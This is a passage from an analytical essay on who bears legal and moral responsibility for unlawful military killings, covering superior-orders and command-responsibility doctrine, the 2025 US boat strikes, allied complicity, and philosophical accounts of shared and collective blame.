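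That ruling is useful for future coalitions, because a state that reserves the right to prosecute its own soldiers can't easily say that investigating them is someone else's job. But Hanan had complained only about the investigation, so the judges did not have to decide whether the bombing was lawful or how Germany and the United States should share responsibility for it. German courts had by then refused him compensation, issuing the final civil ruling in October 2016, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*.

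### Ramstein, 2025

Germany played a smaller part in American drone strikes in Yemen by letting the United States use Ramstein Air Base, where a satellite station relays the data that operators use to fly the drones. The human rights organisation ECCHR argues in *No responsibility, no consequences* that the United States could not control its drones over Yemen in real time without that data. In 2014 members of the bin Ali Jaber family, who had lost two relatives in a 2012 strike on the village of Khashamer, sued the German government to make it stop this use of the base.

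They won in part in 2019, when a court in Münster ordered the government to take steps to ensure that the Americans used Ramstein lawfully. A higher court overturned the order in 2020, holding that Germany's diplomatic efforts were enough. On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint. *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reported that the court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The judges found that this case did not meet those conditions.

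This ruling applied the German constitution, not Article 16. The constitutional duty can arise from a danger, before anyone proves that Germany knowingly helped with a particular wrongful act. But the danger has to be systematic, so one unlawful strike would presumably not be enough. The family argued that Germany had known about the relay station and approved it, which made it hard for Germany to plead ignorance of the base's role. Germany could more plausibly say that it lacked evidence of a pattern, and the United States holds most of the records that would reveal one.

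### Allies that withheld intelligence

For years Britain, which has territories in the Caribbean, helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The US Coast Guard then boarded them, detained the crews and seized the cargo. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats instead. That November, Bertrand (2025) reported in CNN's *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The suspension had by then lasted more than a month, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, which reported that the strikes had killed 83 people.

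British officers would have been passing on the same kind of information as before, but they could now expect the Americans to use it differently. Article 16 requires knowledge of the circumstances, and no ally could easily claim to lack that knowledge after the US government had published videos of the first strikes.

Himes and Castro (2025), two members of the House intelligence committee, wrote that Colombia and the Netherlands, like Britain, had reportedly limited their intelligence sharing or intended to. According to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025), Canada kept working with the U.S. Coast Guard but told the Americans that it did not want its intelligence used for the strikes. It is hard for Canada to check that this condition is met, because it can't easily follow a boat's position through American systems after sharing it.

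The reports about Britain and Canada rest on anonymous sources, and the British government would not comment on intelligence matters. If the reports are accurate, the allies changed what they did because they feared complicity, even though no court was involved. The strikes continued without their help.

### An ally's standard and one's own duty

An officer may be unsure whose standard applies when an ally supplies a recommendation from an AI system. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical Australian commander who receives such a recommendation. The partner's staff have spent sixteen hours studying the target, and the partner's software gives a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the partner's standard or Australia's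 applies.

According to the article, an ally's targeting standard belongs to the ally, while an Australian commander answers to Australian law. It notes that the United States, Britain and NATO each describe the required human judgment differently, and that Australia has not chosen among them in published doctrine. In practice, Australian commanders use whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

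The legal point is sound, because a state answers for its own organs and a commander's duties don't pass to whoever wrote the software. The Kunduz case also supports it, although there the separation of standards helped the officer. The prosecutors judged Klein by German and international law and set aside the coalition's stricter rules.

It is harder to see how the commander could carry out the duty. Porter and colleagues think it reasonable to assign a duty only if the person can fulfil it with the support available. The article suggests a short script for the legal officer, whose first question is whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI". It also reminds officers that they can say no. But if Australia has gathered no information of its own, it will often hold no such verification. A commander who took the script seriously would then have to refuse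 many of the ally's targets, and would probably come under pressure to stop asking.

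## What does an order do to the responsibility of those who give it and obey it?

An Australian commander who turns down an ally's target is only declining a proposal, but a soldier who refuses a superior's order may go to prison, because armies depend on obedience. When soldiers have killed unlawfully on orders, courts have therefore had to decide how far the order excuses them and how to treat superiors who gave the order or let the killing happen.

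### Superior orders, from Leipzig to My Lai

The defence of superior orders is the claim that an accused person was obeying a command. Germany's supreme court considered this defence in Leipzig in 1921, when it tried Germans whom the Allies had accused of war crimes. One of them, the submarine commander Karl Neumann, had torpedoed the British hospital ship *Dover Castle* in the Mediterranean in 1917. The German admiralty had ordered attacks on such ships, claiming that Britain was using them for military purposes. German military law made the superior alone responsible for a criminal order, unless the subordinate went beyond it or knew that it required a crime. Neumann had believed the admiralty's claim, so the judges acquitted him. They considered the admirals responsible, but the court never tried them.

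The judges decided differently about the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship that another submarine sank off Ireland in June 1918. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, then had his crew shell the lifeboats, apparently to leave no witnesses, and 234 people died. Patzig had disappeared by 1921, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, who had kept watch during the shelling. The judges sentenced each to four years, reasoning that everyone knew it was unlawful to kill shipwrecked people in lifeboats. Both men soon escaped. Neumann could not have checked the admiralty's claims from inside a submarine, but Dithmar and Boldt could see that their crew was firing on lifeboats.

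In 1945 the Allies wrote a stricter rule for the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the surviving leaders of Nazi Germany. An order could reduce a defendant's punishment but could not remove guilt. Without this rule, nearly all the defendants could have blamed Hitler, who was dead. The judges added that the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible", which could excuse someone who would have been shot for refusing. Such cases seem to have been rare. In a 1992 book about German policemen who shot Jews in Poland, the historian Christopher Browning reported that no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials had documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

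Courts still needed a test for which orders a soldier must refuse, and an Israeli judge wrote the best-known one. On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war in Sinai, its border police enforced a curfew on Arab villages inside Israel, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. Half an hour after the curfew was announced, people from Kafr Qasim were walking home from their fields, unaware of it (Al-Monitor, 2016). The police killed 49 of them, including women and children.

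The presiding judge, Benjamin Halevy, ruled that a soldier must refuse an order if its unlawfulness waves "like a black flag" over it. A technical or obscure illegality is not enough. Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'* quotes Halevy as describing an illegality that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart". *Black flag at a crossroads*, a study of the trial, notes that the judgment established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law. Under that doctrine, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the unlawfulness is obvious.

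This test relies on the soldier's conscience, which training or hatred can dull. But it was not too demanding at Kafr Qasim, since officers in other villages had received the same order from the same battalion commander and told their men to hold fire. An autonomous weapon could not have done this. The punishments were less impressive than the judgment. The court convicted eight men and sentenced the battalion commander to 17 years, but all eight were out of prison by early 1960. Another court acquitted the brigade commander of murder and fined him a token sum for exceeding his authority.

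American law uses a similar test. In March 1968 US soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai, in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings. Medina denied it. The military judge told the jury that any such order would not excuse Calley if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 the jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. On appeal his lawyers argued that this standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary understanding, but the court replied that nobody could have thought it lawful to shoot infants and unarmed captives. Calley served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. A different jury acquitted Medina, and no one else was convicted of the killings.

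### The three conditions of Article 33

The most widely accepted modern rule is Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under this rule, an order relieves a subordinate of responsibility only if the subordinate was legally obliged to obey it, the subordinate did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The article adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence applies mainly to war crimes.

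If a sergeant orders a private to shoot two bound prisoners, the private cannot rely on the defence of superior orders, because the order is manifestly unlawful. The defence fails even if the private has a general duty to obey the sergeant and, through poor training, believes the order is lawful.

An order to bomb a bank that holds a militia's money and has clerks inside is harder to judge. The United States treats property that sustains an enemy's war effort as a military objective, and in 2016 it bombed Islamic State's cash stores in Mosul. Many lawyers elsewhere count only property that contributes more directly to the fighting. If a court later holds that the bank was a civilian building, a pilot who had a duty to obey and honestly thought the attack lawful has a good defence, because even specialists disagree about such targets. The commander who chose the bank can't use that defence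 without also having received an order.

Article 33 deals with mistakes about the law, so it matters less often than this might suggest. The pilot in the invented strike on the militia's house was mistaken about the facts. Someone who does not know that a family is upstairs generally lacks the mens rea for a crime, and so does not need a defence based on orders.

### Command responsibility

A superior who orders a crime is guilty of it in the ordinary way. Command responsibility covers superiors who gave no such order but failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

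The most famous case of command responsibility, that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, was also one of the most doubtful. Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944, and in early 1945 troops nominally under his command massacred civilians in Manila. He was in the mountains to the north, and the American offensive had wrecked his communications. A US military commission convicted him of failing to control his troops, without clearly finding that he had known of the massacres. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank Murphy pointed out in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and were now punishing him for losing it.

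Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove more. The commander must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, which means the actual ability to prevent or punish it. The prosecutor must also show that the commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop it or refer it to investigators. The crime must have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The standard of knowledge is higher for a civilian superior, such as a minister, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

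The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba showed how hard this is to prove. Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president, and they murdered, raped and looted there. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had convicted him partly of acts outside the charges. They had also not properly considered how little a commander could do from another country, the majority said, and had discounted the steps he did take, including a letter to the Central African authorities about the allegations. After that ruling, a prosecutor has to show which measures were open to the commander at the time, not just list everything he might have done with hindsight. Critics replied that distant commanders would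 find it easier to escape conviction by opening an inquiry that achieves little.

The limits on the defense of superior orders stop subordinates from passing all the responsibility up to whoever gave the order, and command responsibility stops superiors from leaving it all with the people who did the killing. But both doctrines apply only when there has been a crime. If every official behind a strike made an honest mistake, as may have happened at Minab, there is no crime for which a court could hold their commander liable under Article 28. Article 28 also requires that the commander had subordinates, and lawyers doubt that a machine can count as a subordinate.

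### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The first American strike on a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean raised questions under both doctrines. A missile killed nine of the eleven people aboard and capsized the boat, leaving two men on the overturned hull. About 45 minutes later, Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second attack, which killed both men.

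The administration's legal case rests on its disputed claim that it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. A classified Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the drugs as lawful targets because they pay for the cartels' violence, and concludes that Americans who take part in the strikes can't be prosecuted. The argument for targeting the drugs resembles the one for bombing a militia's bank, but it is weaker because it fails if there is no armed conflict. The opinion still helps the people who carried out the first attack, because it is hard to show that an order was manifestly unlawful when the government's own lawyers had approved the policy behind it.

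That reasoning does little to defend the second attack, because the law of armed conflict protects the shipwrecked. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, and cites the *Llandovery Castle* judgment. A group of former military lawyers argued that killing the survivors was a war crime if there was an armed conflict, and murder otherwise.

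Who ordered what is still disputed. In November 2025, *The Washington Post*, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Hegseth, the defence secretary, had given a spoken order beforehand to leave no survivors. The Pentagon called the account completely false. Officials who spoke to *The New York Times* said Hegseth had ordered a lethal strike but had not said what to do if anyone survived, and gave no further order after seeing video of the survivors. Bradley told members of Congress there had been no order to kill everyone. The White House said Hegseth had authorised the strikes and Bradley had acted within his authority and the law.

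*U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer before attacking again. According to a member of Congress who described a classified briefing to Turse, Bradley said that the lawyer considered a further strike lawful and that nobody in the room objected. The men had waved at the aircraft above them, but an official familiar with his thinking said that Bradley did not see a "two-arm surrender". But shipwrecked people who commit no hostile act are protected whether or not they surrender.

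Bradley reportedly gave lawmakers another reason, that the wreck might still hold cocaine the survivors could deliver. If the cocaine was a lawful target, the two deaths might count as incidental harm. But the men were adrift on the capsized hull for 45 minutes, which makes haste a poor excuse, and it is hard to see why American forces could not have tried to pick them up before sinking it.

A lawyer's advice is not an order, so Article 33 would not help an admiral who acted on it, even if the United States belonged to the court. The crew who launched the missiles could plead that they had an order and that a senior lawyer had cleared it. But if they saw the survivors on their screens, they were in much the same position as Dithmar and Boldt. Hegseth's responsibility depends on what he said before the attack and also on what he did afterwards. He publicly gave Bradley his "100% support",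 but if the second attack was a crime, by the standard of Article 28 a superior who learned of it had a duty to have it investigated.

By 1 December 2026, the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the latest strike, on 30 November, killed six. The military reportedly changed its procedures after September 2025 to provide for the rescue of survivors. Even so, a count by the Washington Office on Latin America, cited in the news item *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause*, includes 23 people who survived a strike but were never recovered.

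In August 2026 the Pentagon reported that the boat strikes had killed no civilians (Turse, 2026, *Total Whitewash*). If the Pentagon counts everyone aboard a targeted boat as an enemy, its count of civilian deaths would almost certainly be zero.

### The dispute over refusing illegal orders

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, five of them veterans and one a former CIA officer, released a video addressed to American troops. In it, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "You can refuse illegal orders." Good Morning America noted that the six did not specify which orders they meant. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, Kelly was the only one still subject to military discipline, because he was a military retiree.

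Hegseth called the video sedition and censured Kelly in a letter that proposed reducing his rank and pay and raised the possibility of prosecution. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth*, the letter also objected to Kelly's criticism of the boat strikes, including the attack on the two survivors. Kelly sued, and a federal judge blocked the punishment on 12 February 2026.

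The government appealed, relying mainly on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the imprisonment of an officer who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. In that decision, the Court stressed the "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the armed forces (Reason, 2026). The government also argued that Kelly's later remarks showed he was really encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. At the May hearing, most of the judges seemed ready to side with Kelly, Cole reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

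Kelly's sentence was accurate but mild, since American law requires troops to refuse a clearly illegal order. The government has a point that a general call to refuse leaves frightened or opinionated soldiers to decide which orders are illegal, but the law also leaves that decision to them, at their own risk. American military rules let a court presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. A soldier who wrongly refuses can therefore be convicted, while one who wrongly obeys risks conviction only if the order was plainly illegal, so most soldiers who are unsure will obey.

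### Is it wrong to obey in an unjust war?

Philosophers disagree about whether obedience can justify taking part in a war that should not be fought. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers who fight in an unjust war are to blame only if they fight it unjustly. They seldom choose the war, and their government tells them that it is just. Because soldiers on both sides endanger each other once they are fighting, Walzer concludes that they have an equal right to kill. But how they treat a prisoner or a villager is largely up to them. International law divides responsibility in a similar way, since only leaders can commit the crime of aggression. If the boat campaign counts as a war, Walzer's view would excuse the crew for the first attack on 2 September but not for the second.

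The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that people don't lose their right not to be killed just by being dangerous. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber becomes dangerous to the robber, but the robber does not gain a right to shoot the guard. Likewise, soldiers who defend their country against an invasion have done nothing to lose their rights. It seems Walzer should concede that ignorance and fear may excuse the invading soldiers but do not give them a right to kill.

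In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan concludes that an order can't make it permissible for a soldier to kill someone they would otherwise have no right to kill. Soldiers in an unjust war act wrongly even if they follow every rule, although they may deserve little blame. McMahan would still have the law treat soldiers on both sides equally, because every army believes its cause is just. On this view, even the first attack on the boat was wrong unless the people aboard had done something that made them liable to be killed, and carrying cocaine hardly seems enough.

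The philosopher Seth Lazar has found a serious difficulty in McMahan's position, because many soldiers in an unjust war contribute almost nothing to it. If a small share of responsibility is enough to make a person liable to be killed, many civilians who pay taxes or vote for the war are liable too. If it takes a large share, many of the soldiers are not liable, and even the defenders are not permitted to shoot them. McMahan can answer that killing a taxpayer achieves nothing, but then the civilian's safety rests uncomfortably on being useless as a target.

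David Estlund defends obedience, within limits, in his 2007 paper "On Following Orders in an Unjust War". He compares the soldier to a jailer who holds a prisoner after a fair trial. If the jury made an honest mistake and the prisoner is innocent, the jailer is still right to carry out the sentence, because a system in which each jailer retried the case would be worse. Similarly, if a democracy decides on war through a process that is reasonably good at getting such decisions right, its soldiers may and should obey even when the decision is mistaken. The duty to obey lapses if the war is so plainly unjust that no honest process could have produced it.

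The comparison is questionable because the prisoner had a hearing. A court must let the accused answer the charge, but a parliament that votes for war has no such duty to the foreigners its soldiers will kill, and those foreigners have no vote. It is hard to see how a process could take away the rights of people it never had to consider. The boat strikes might not meet even Estlund's own conditions. The Senate did reject attempts to limit them, but Congress never voted to authorise the campaign, and the administration kept its main legal opinion secret.

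## How much blame does each person bear when many share in a killing?

The rules on orders deal with a superior and a subordinate, but an intelligence analyst and a military lawyer may work on the same strike without ever meeting. The difficulty of blaming any one of them is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so freely and knowingly.

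Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argued that asking these questions achieves more than people expect, provided that investigators describe the outcome narrowly. In the invented strike on the militia's house, no single official killed the seven members of the family, but an analyst passed on a six-day-old report without comment, and somebody failed to settle who would check the house again. Thompson also accepts ignorance less readily as an excuse. Officials can be to blame without having foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, because some mistakes are so common in organisations that any competent official should guard against them. Using old intelligence is surely one of these, so the fact that nobody mentioned the date is a weak excuse for the commander.

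Even so, Thompson concedes that after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm may still seem far greater than the faults that led to it.

### Does sharing reduce blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in a 1985 paper, "Sharing Responsibility", that blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among the people who share it. If five people plan a murder and carry it out together, each of them is a murderer, and no court would divide one life sentence among them. Compensation can be divided, but if the analyst was reckless, the lawyer's carelessness does not make the analyst less reckless.

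Zimmerman is right about the murderers, but they all know what they are doing. The officials behind a strike may each deserve little blame, mainly because each knows too little or does too little wrong, rather than because many people share the blame. Thompson notes, though, that people who bear some responsibility are less likely to recognize it when many others are involved.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable even when their own contribution made no difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Some 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would have burned even without any one of them. Kutz rejects two principles that would each let every airman deny responsibility for the firestorm. The first is that people answer only for harm they made a difference to, and the second is that they answer only for events they control.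 Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that Kutz instead holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, which means doing their own task as a contribution to a shared end. Under this account, a navigator who plots a course to Dresden so that the bombers can attack it can truthfully say, with the others, "we did it".

*Complicitous Accountability* (2000), a chapter of Kutz's book on complicity, argues that everyone who intentionally participates is accountable in some form, but that this does not make them equally to blame. The right response to each person depends on their relation to the victims and to the other participants.

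All five officials in the invented strike cross the threshold, including the pilot, who looked blameless by Feinberg's test. That is plausible up to a point, because a pilot who told the surviving relatives that the bombing had nothing to do with him would be evading something. However, the officials shared the aim of killing militia leaders and hit the family by mistake, whereas the crews over Dresden bombed the city on purpose. The pilot is still accountable for the deaths under Kutz's principle, because it covers harm that a group causes as well as wrongs it sets out to do. But it does not settle whether the relatives may resent the pilot or should only expect an explanation.

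Kutz's account also depends on what people intend, and people can describe their intentions to suit themselves. He imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for work that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense without the department's purpose, and that she can't really believe otherwise. Pauer-Studer objects that some people can deceive themselves into believing that their work is separate from its purpose. She would instead judge Miriam's claim by the institution's rules and aims. By that standard, an analyst who labels buildings for a targeting database can't coherently claim to have nothing to do with targeting, whatever the analyst intends.

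### Those who decide and those who carry out

Kutz's airmen share a goal as partners, but in an army some people decide what others will do. Bazargan-Forward (2023) observes in *Ulterior Motives and Moral Injury in War* that one person normally both chooses an action and performs it. When a captain has authority over a pilot, they divide these roles, so the captain deliberates and the pilot carries out the decision. The captain's order gives the pilot a reason to act and a reason to disregard many of the considerations against it.

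In Bazargan-Forward's example, a captain orders a pilot to bomb a munitions factory. The attack will kill dozens of villagers nearby but is morally permissible because it will help to end an unjust war. The captain wants the villagers dead, but the pilot doesn't know this and intends only to destroy the factory. Bazargan-Forward infers that the captain's reasons determine the purpose of what the pilot does. On this view, killing the villagers was a purpose of the pilot's conduct, but the captain is accountable for that purpose and is the one from whom a victim must seek an explanation.

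Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, doubts that authority alone can make one person accountable for the purpose of another's act. Suppose an athlete hires a thug to injure a rival. The thug forgets the agreement and later attacks the rival because she insulted him in the street. On Bazargan-Forward's account, the athlete is still accountable for the purpose of the attack, because the agreement was in force and the thug did what it required. Blomberg replies that the athlete's reasons played no part in the attack, and this seems right. If a general's order to bomb a house never reaches the crew, but they bomb it for their own reasons, the general's motives can't explain the deaths.

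Bazargan-Forward's account explains how a superior's purpose reaches a subordinate, so it is most useful when that purpose is bad. Nobody had a bad purpose in the invented strike. The problem was old information whose date nobody had checked. The account is little help with that problem, because most of the information passes up a chain of command, while purposes pass down it.

### Three officers and two questions

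Even the decision to attack may be split among several people. Suppose three officers must judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. An attack is justified only if the answer to both questions is yes.

| | Is the target military? | Is the civilian harm acceptable? | Should the strike go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
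| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on each question separately, the strike goes ahead, although two of the three think it shouldn't. If they must also vote on a third question, whether the intelligence is current, the strike can go ahead even though all three oppose it. This happens when each officer says no to a different question, because every question still passes by two votes to one.

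An army that wants to avoid rejecting justified strikes has a reason to have its officers vote on each question separately, although this also approves more unjustified ones. Suppose each officer answers each question correctly four times in five, independently of the others. If a strike is justified, separate votes approve it about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a single vote on the whole strike. If the target is military but the harm is unacceptable, separate votes wrongly approve the strike about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a single vote.

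The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that nobody is individually responsible when a group does something that all its members opposed. Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*, and their reasoning applies to Officer B in the table. Officer C voted that the target was not military, so the strike needed B's vote that it was, and B therefore helped to cause the strike. B could have prevented it by voting as C did. Braham and van Hees consider it reasonable to misreport one judgment to get the right result, so they would hold B responsible.

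That may be acceptable on a hiring committee, but it is bad advice for a targeting staff. Others rely on officers to record honestly what a building is, and a false entry may mislead them long afterwards. Pettit's view is therefore more persuasive here, but only if B can do nothing except answer yes or no to the two questions. B could also tell the commander that the strike as a whole is wrong. An officer who sees the result and keeps quiet deserves blame for keeping quiet. If the procedure does not allow this objection, whoever designed it is to blame.

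### Blaming the organisation

The three officers collectively judged that the strike was justified, though most of them individually judged that it wasn't. A group that forms judgments through a settled procedure and acts on them can therefore hold views that are not just the sum of its members' views. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue from cases like this one that such a group is an agent in its own right. In a 2007 paper, "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit set three conditions for holding a group responsible: it must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge what is at stake, and control what it does. He added that if nobody ever blamed groups, people could organise themselves to do harm together without anyone being to blame.

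Devitt grants the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt. The philosopher Stephanie Collins answers it in "I, Volkswagen" (2022). An organisation is made up of people, and Collins argues that under certain conditions a member's recognition that "we did wrong" is the organisation's own awareness of its wrongdoing. The Dutch defence minister's apology in Hawija might be an example, if the minister meant it.

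The air force in the invented strike meets Pettit's conditions fairly easily. It could have required newer footage, and it had lawyers and analysts to explain why that mattered. Blaming the air force also seems to fit the scale of the harm better than blaming one careless analyst. Thompson objects to blaming *only* the organisation. Individual members would still suffer many of the consequences and have to carry out the reforms, but all would count as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they had done.

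Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, treats collective responsibility as something individuals hold jointly. In his example, a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds them jointly responsible for killing the man, and each individually responsible for their own task. This account works well when they all intended the killing, but it is harder to extend to the killing of a family that nobody knew was there.

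*Accountability for Killing* (Crawford, 2013) examines civilian deaths that result from an army's training, weapons and tactics. Crawford considers these deaths foreseeable even when nobody intends them, and argues that it is a mistake to blame individuals for them. She holds the US military responsible as an organisation, and thinks it showed that it could act on that responsibility. When American commanders saw that civilian deaths were losing them support, they changed their doctrine to give civilians more protection, and fewer died.

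General McChrystal's restrictions on air strikes in 2009 were part of that change, and they suggest that Crawford excuses individuals too readily, because one man had the power to change the rules. A commander with the same power who knew how many civilians were dying and left the rules alone would personally deserve blame. Crawford is more convincing about the crews and junior officers who must follow those rules.

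### Three offices with one fact each

An organisation can also take a risk that none of its members has knowingly accepted. Suppose three offices must each certify one fact before the militia's house can be bombed. One certifies that the command post is there, another that the leaders will be in it that night, and a third that no civilians are in the building. Each office is 90 per cent confident and says so. If the facts are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. In more than a quarter of such strikes, at least one of the certifications would be wrong. To raise the probability that all three are true to 90 per cent, each office would need to be about 96.5 per cent confident.

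Each of these offices judges a different fact, so each adds another way for the strike to go wrong, unlike several reviewers checking the same fact. If their errors are not independent, the chance that all three are right could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent, but nobody in the three offices has the job of finding out. The commander sees three approvals and may think the strike is 90 per cent safe.

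None of the offices was dishonest or careless, so it is hard to blame them even if the family dies. They all took part intentionally, as Kutz requires, but this doesn't show that any of them did wrong. A commander who saw the three figures and didn't combine them is easier to blame. If the form showed only three ticks, the fault lies with the people who designed it. They should also have asked which fact was most likely to be false, because a mistake about civilians could kill a family, while a mistake about the leaders might waste a bomb.

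### The Braham and van Hees theorem

Braham and van Hees asked whether a better procedure could eliminate these difficulties. They count a person as responsible for a feature of an outcome if the person is a capable agent, helped to cause that feature, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They use the same test for causation as Porter and colleagues.

A procedure can go wrong in two ways. It leaves a *void* if an outcome can have a feature for which nobody is responsible. It *fragments* responsibility if people can be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with a hiring committee, but it could also happen in a targeting staff. Suppose three officers are deciding whether to attack a house with a heavy bomb, attack it with a small bomb, or not strike. Each votes for a different option, and the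 chairman breaks the tie in favour of the heavy bomb. The officer who voted for the small bomb shares responsibility for the attack, because a vote for no strike would have made it less likely. The officer who voted for no strike is not responsible for the attack, but is responsible for the rejection of the small bomb. Only the chairman is responsible for both the attack and the rejection of the small bomb.

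The theorem covers decisions with at least three possible outcomes. Any procedure that rules out both voids and fragmentation is a dictatorship, meaning that one person can force any outcome whatever the others do.

The proof begins by assuming a procedure with neither defect. Anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome must then be responsible for all of them, so a person who did everything possible to avoid one feature is responsible for none. If people push for different outcomes and get one that nobody pushed for, each of them did everything possible to avoid getting something other than what they wanted, so nobody is responsible, which is a void. The result must therefore be something that at least one person pushed for. Braham and van Hees next show that if a group gets an outcome when everyone else pushes for something different, it can always get that outcome. They take the smallest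 group that can do so and suppose that it has two or more members. If one member breaks away, either that member or the rest could have forced the original outcome alone, so the group was not the smallest. The smallest group must therefore be a single person. Two people can't each have the power to force a different outcome, so the same person can force every outcome.

An army is a hierarchy, but it is not usually a dictatorship in this sense. The commander in the invented strike could cancel the attack but could not make it happen alone, because the lawyer had to approve it and the pilot could break it off. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, some combination of choices in a system without a dictator will either leave a void or fragment responsibility. The theorem does not show how often such combinations occur, and Braham and van Hees accept that they may never arise in practice.

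They recommend preventing voids and accepting fragmentation. This is sensible in a hierarchy, where people have different tasks and nobody expects the analyst and the pilot to answer for the same things. But each can then argue that someone else was responsible for the feature that mattered most.

The theorem also doesn't give an army a good reason to hand every decision to one general. Braham and van Hees say that a dictatorship would make responsibility unambiguous, but they assume that people know the relevant facts. A general with absolute power and six-day-old footage might still have an excuse, and fewer people could object. In earlier work on committees, they played down voids that arise because everyone has a false but justified belief, since the conditions for them seemed peculiar. They now find that argument unconvincing outside committees, and it is particularly weak for a chain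 of command in which everyone relies on the same file.

### Responsibility for the procedure

Even when nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a paper that a conference fails to review. The assigned reviewer is responsible or, if nobody was assigned, the chair who should have assigned one. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of people decide one after another, each acting once and knowing what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at some level if the group breaks its rule. In the invented strike, that could be whoever should have assigned the second look at the house. The proof is less reassuring for real targeting, because a pilot seldom knows what the analyst did or failed to do.

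Thompson reaches a similar position from studying government failures. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for blaming a "failure of imagination" and reporting that "information was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it. He wants investigators to separate individual mistakes from faults in the organisation's design, and governments to name people who will answer for that design in future. He admits that this adds still more people to those who share responsibility. But if the air force in the invented strike had made one officer responsible for setting the maximum age of footage, the family's relatives would at least have known whom to ask about the six days.

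## What does a machine take over when it selects the target?

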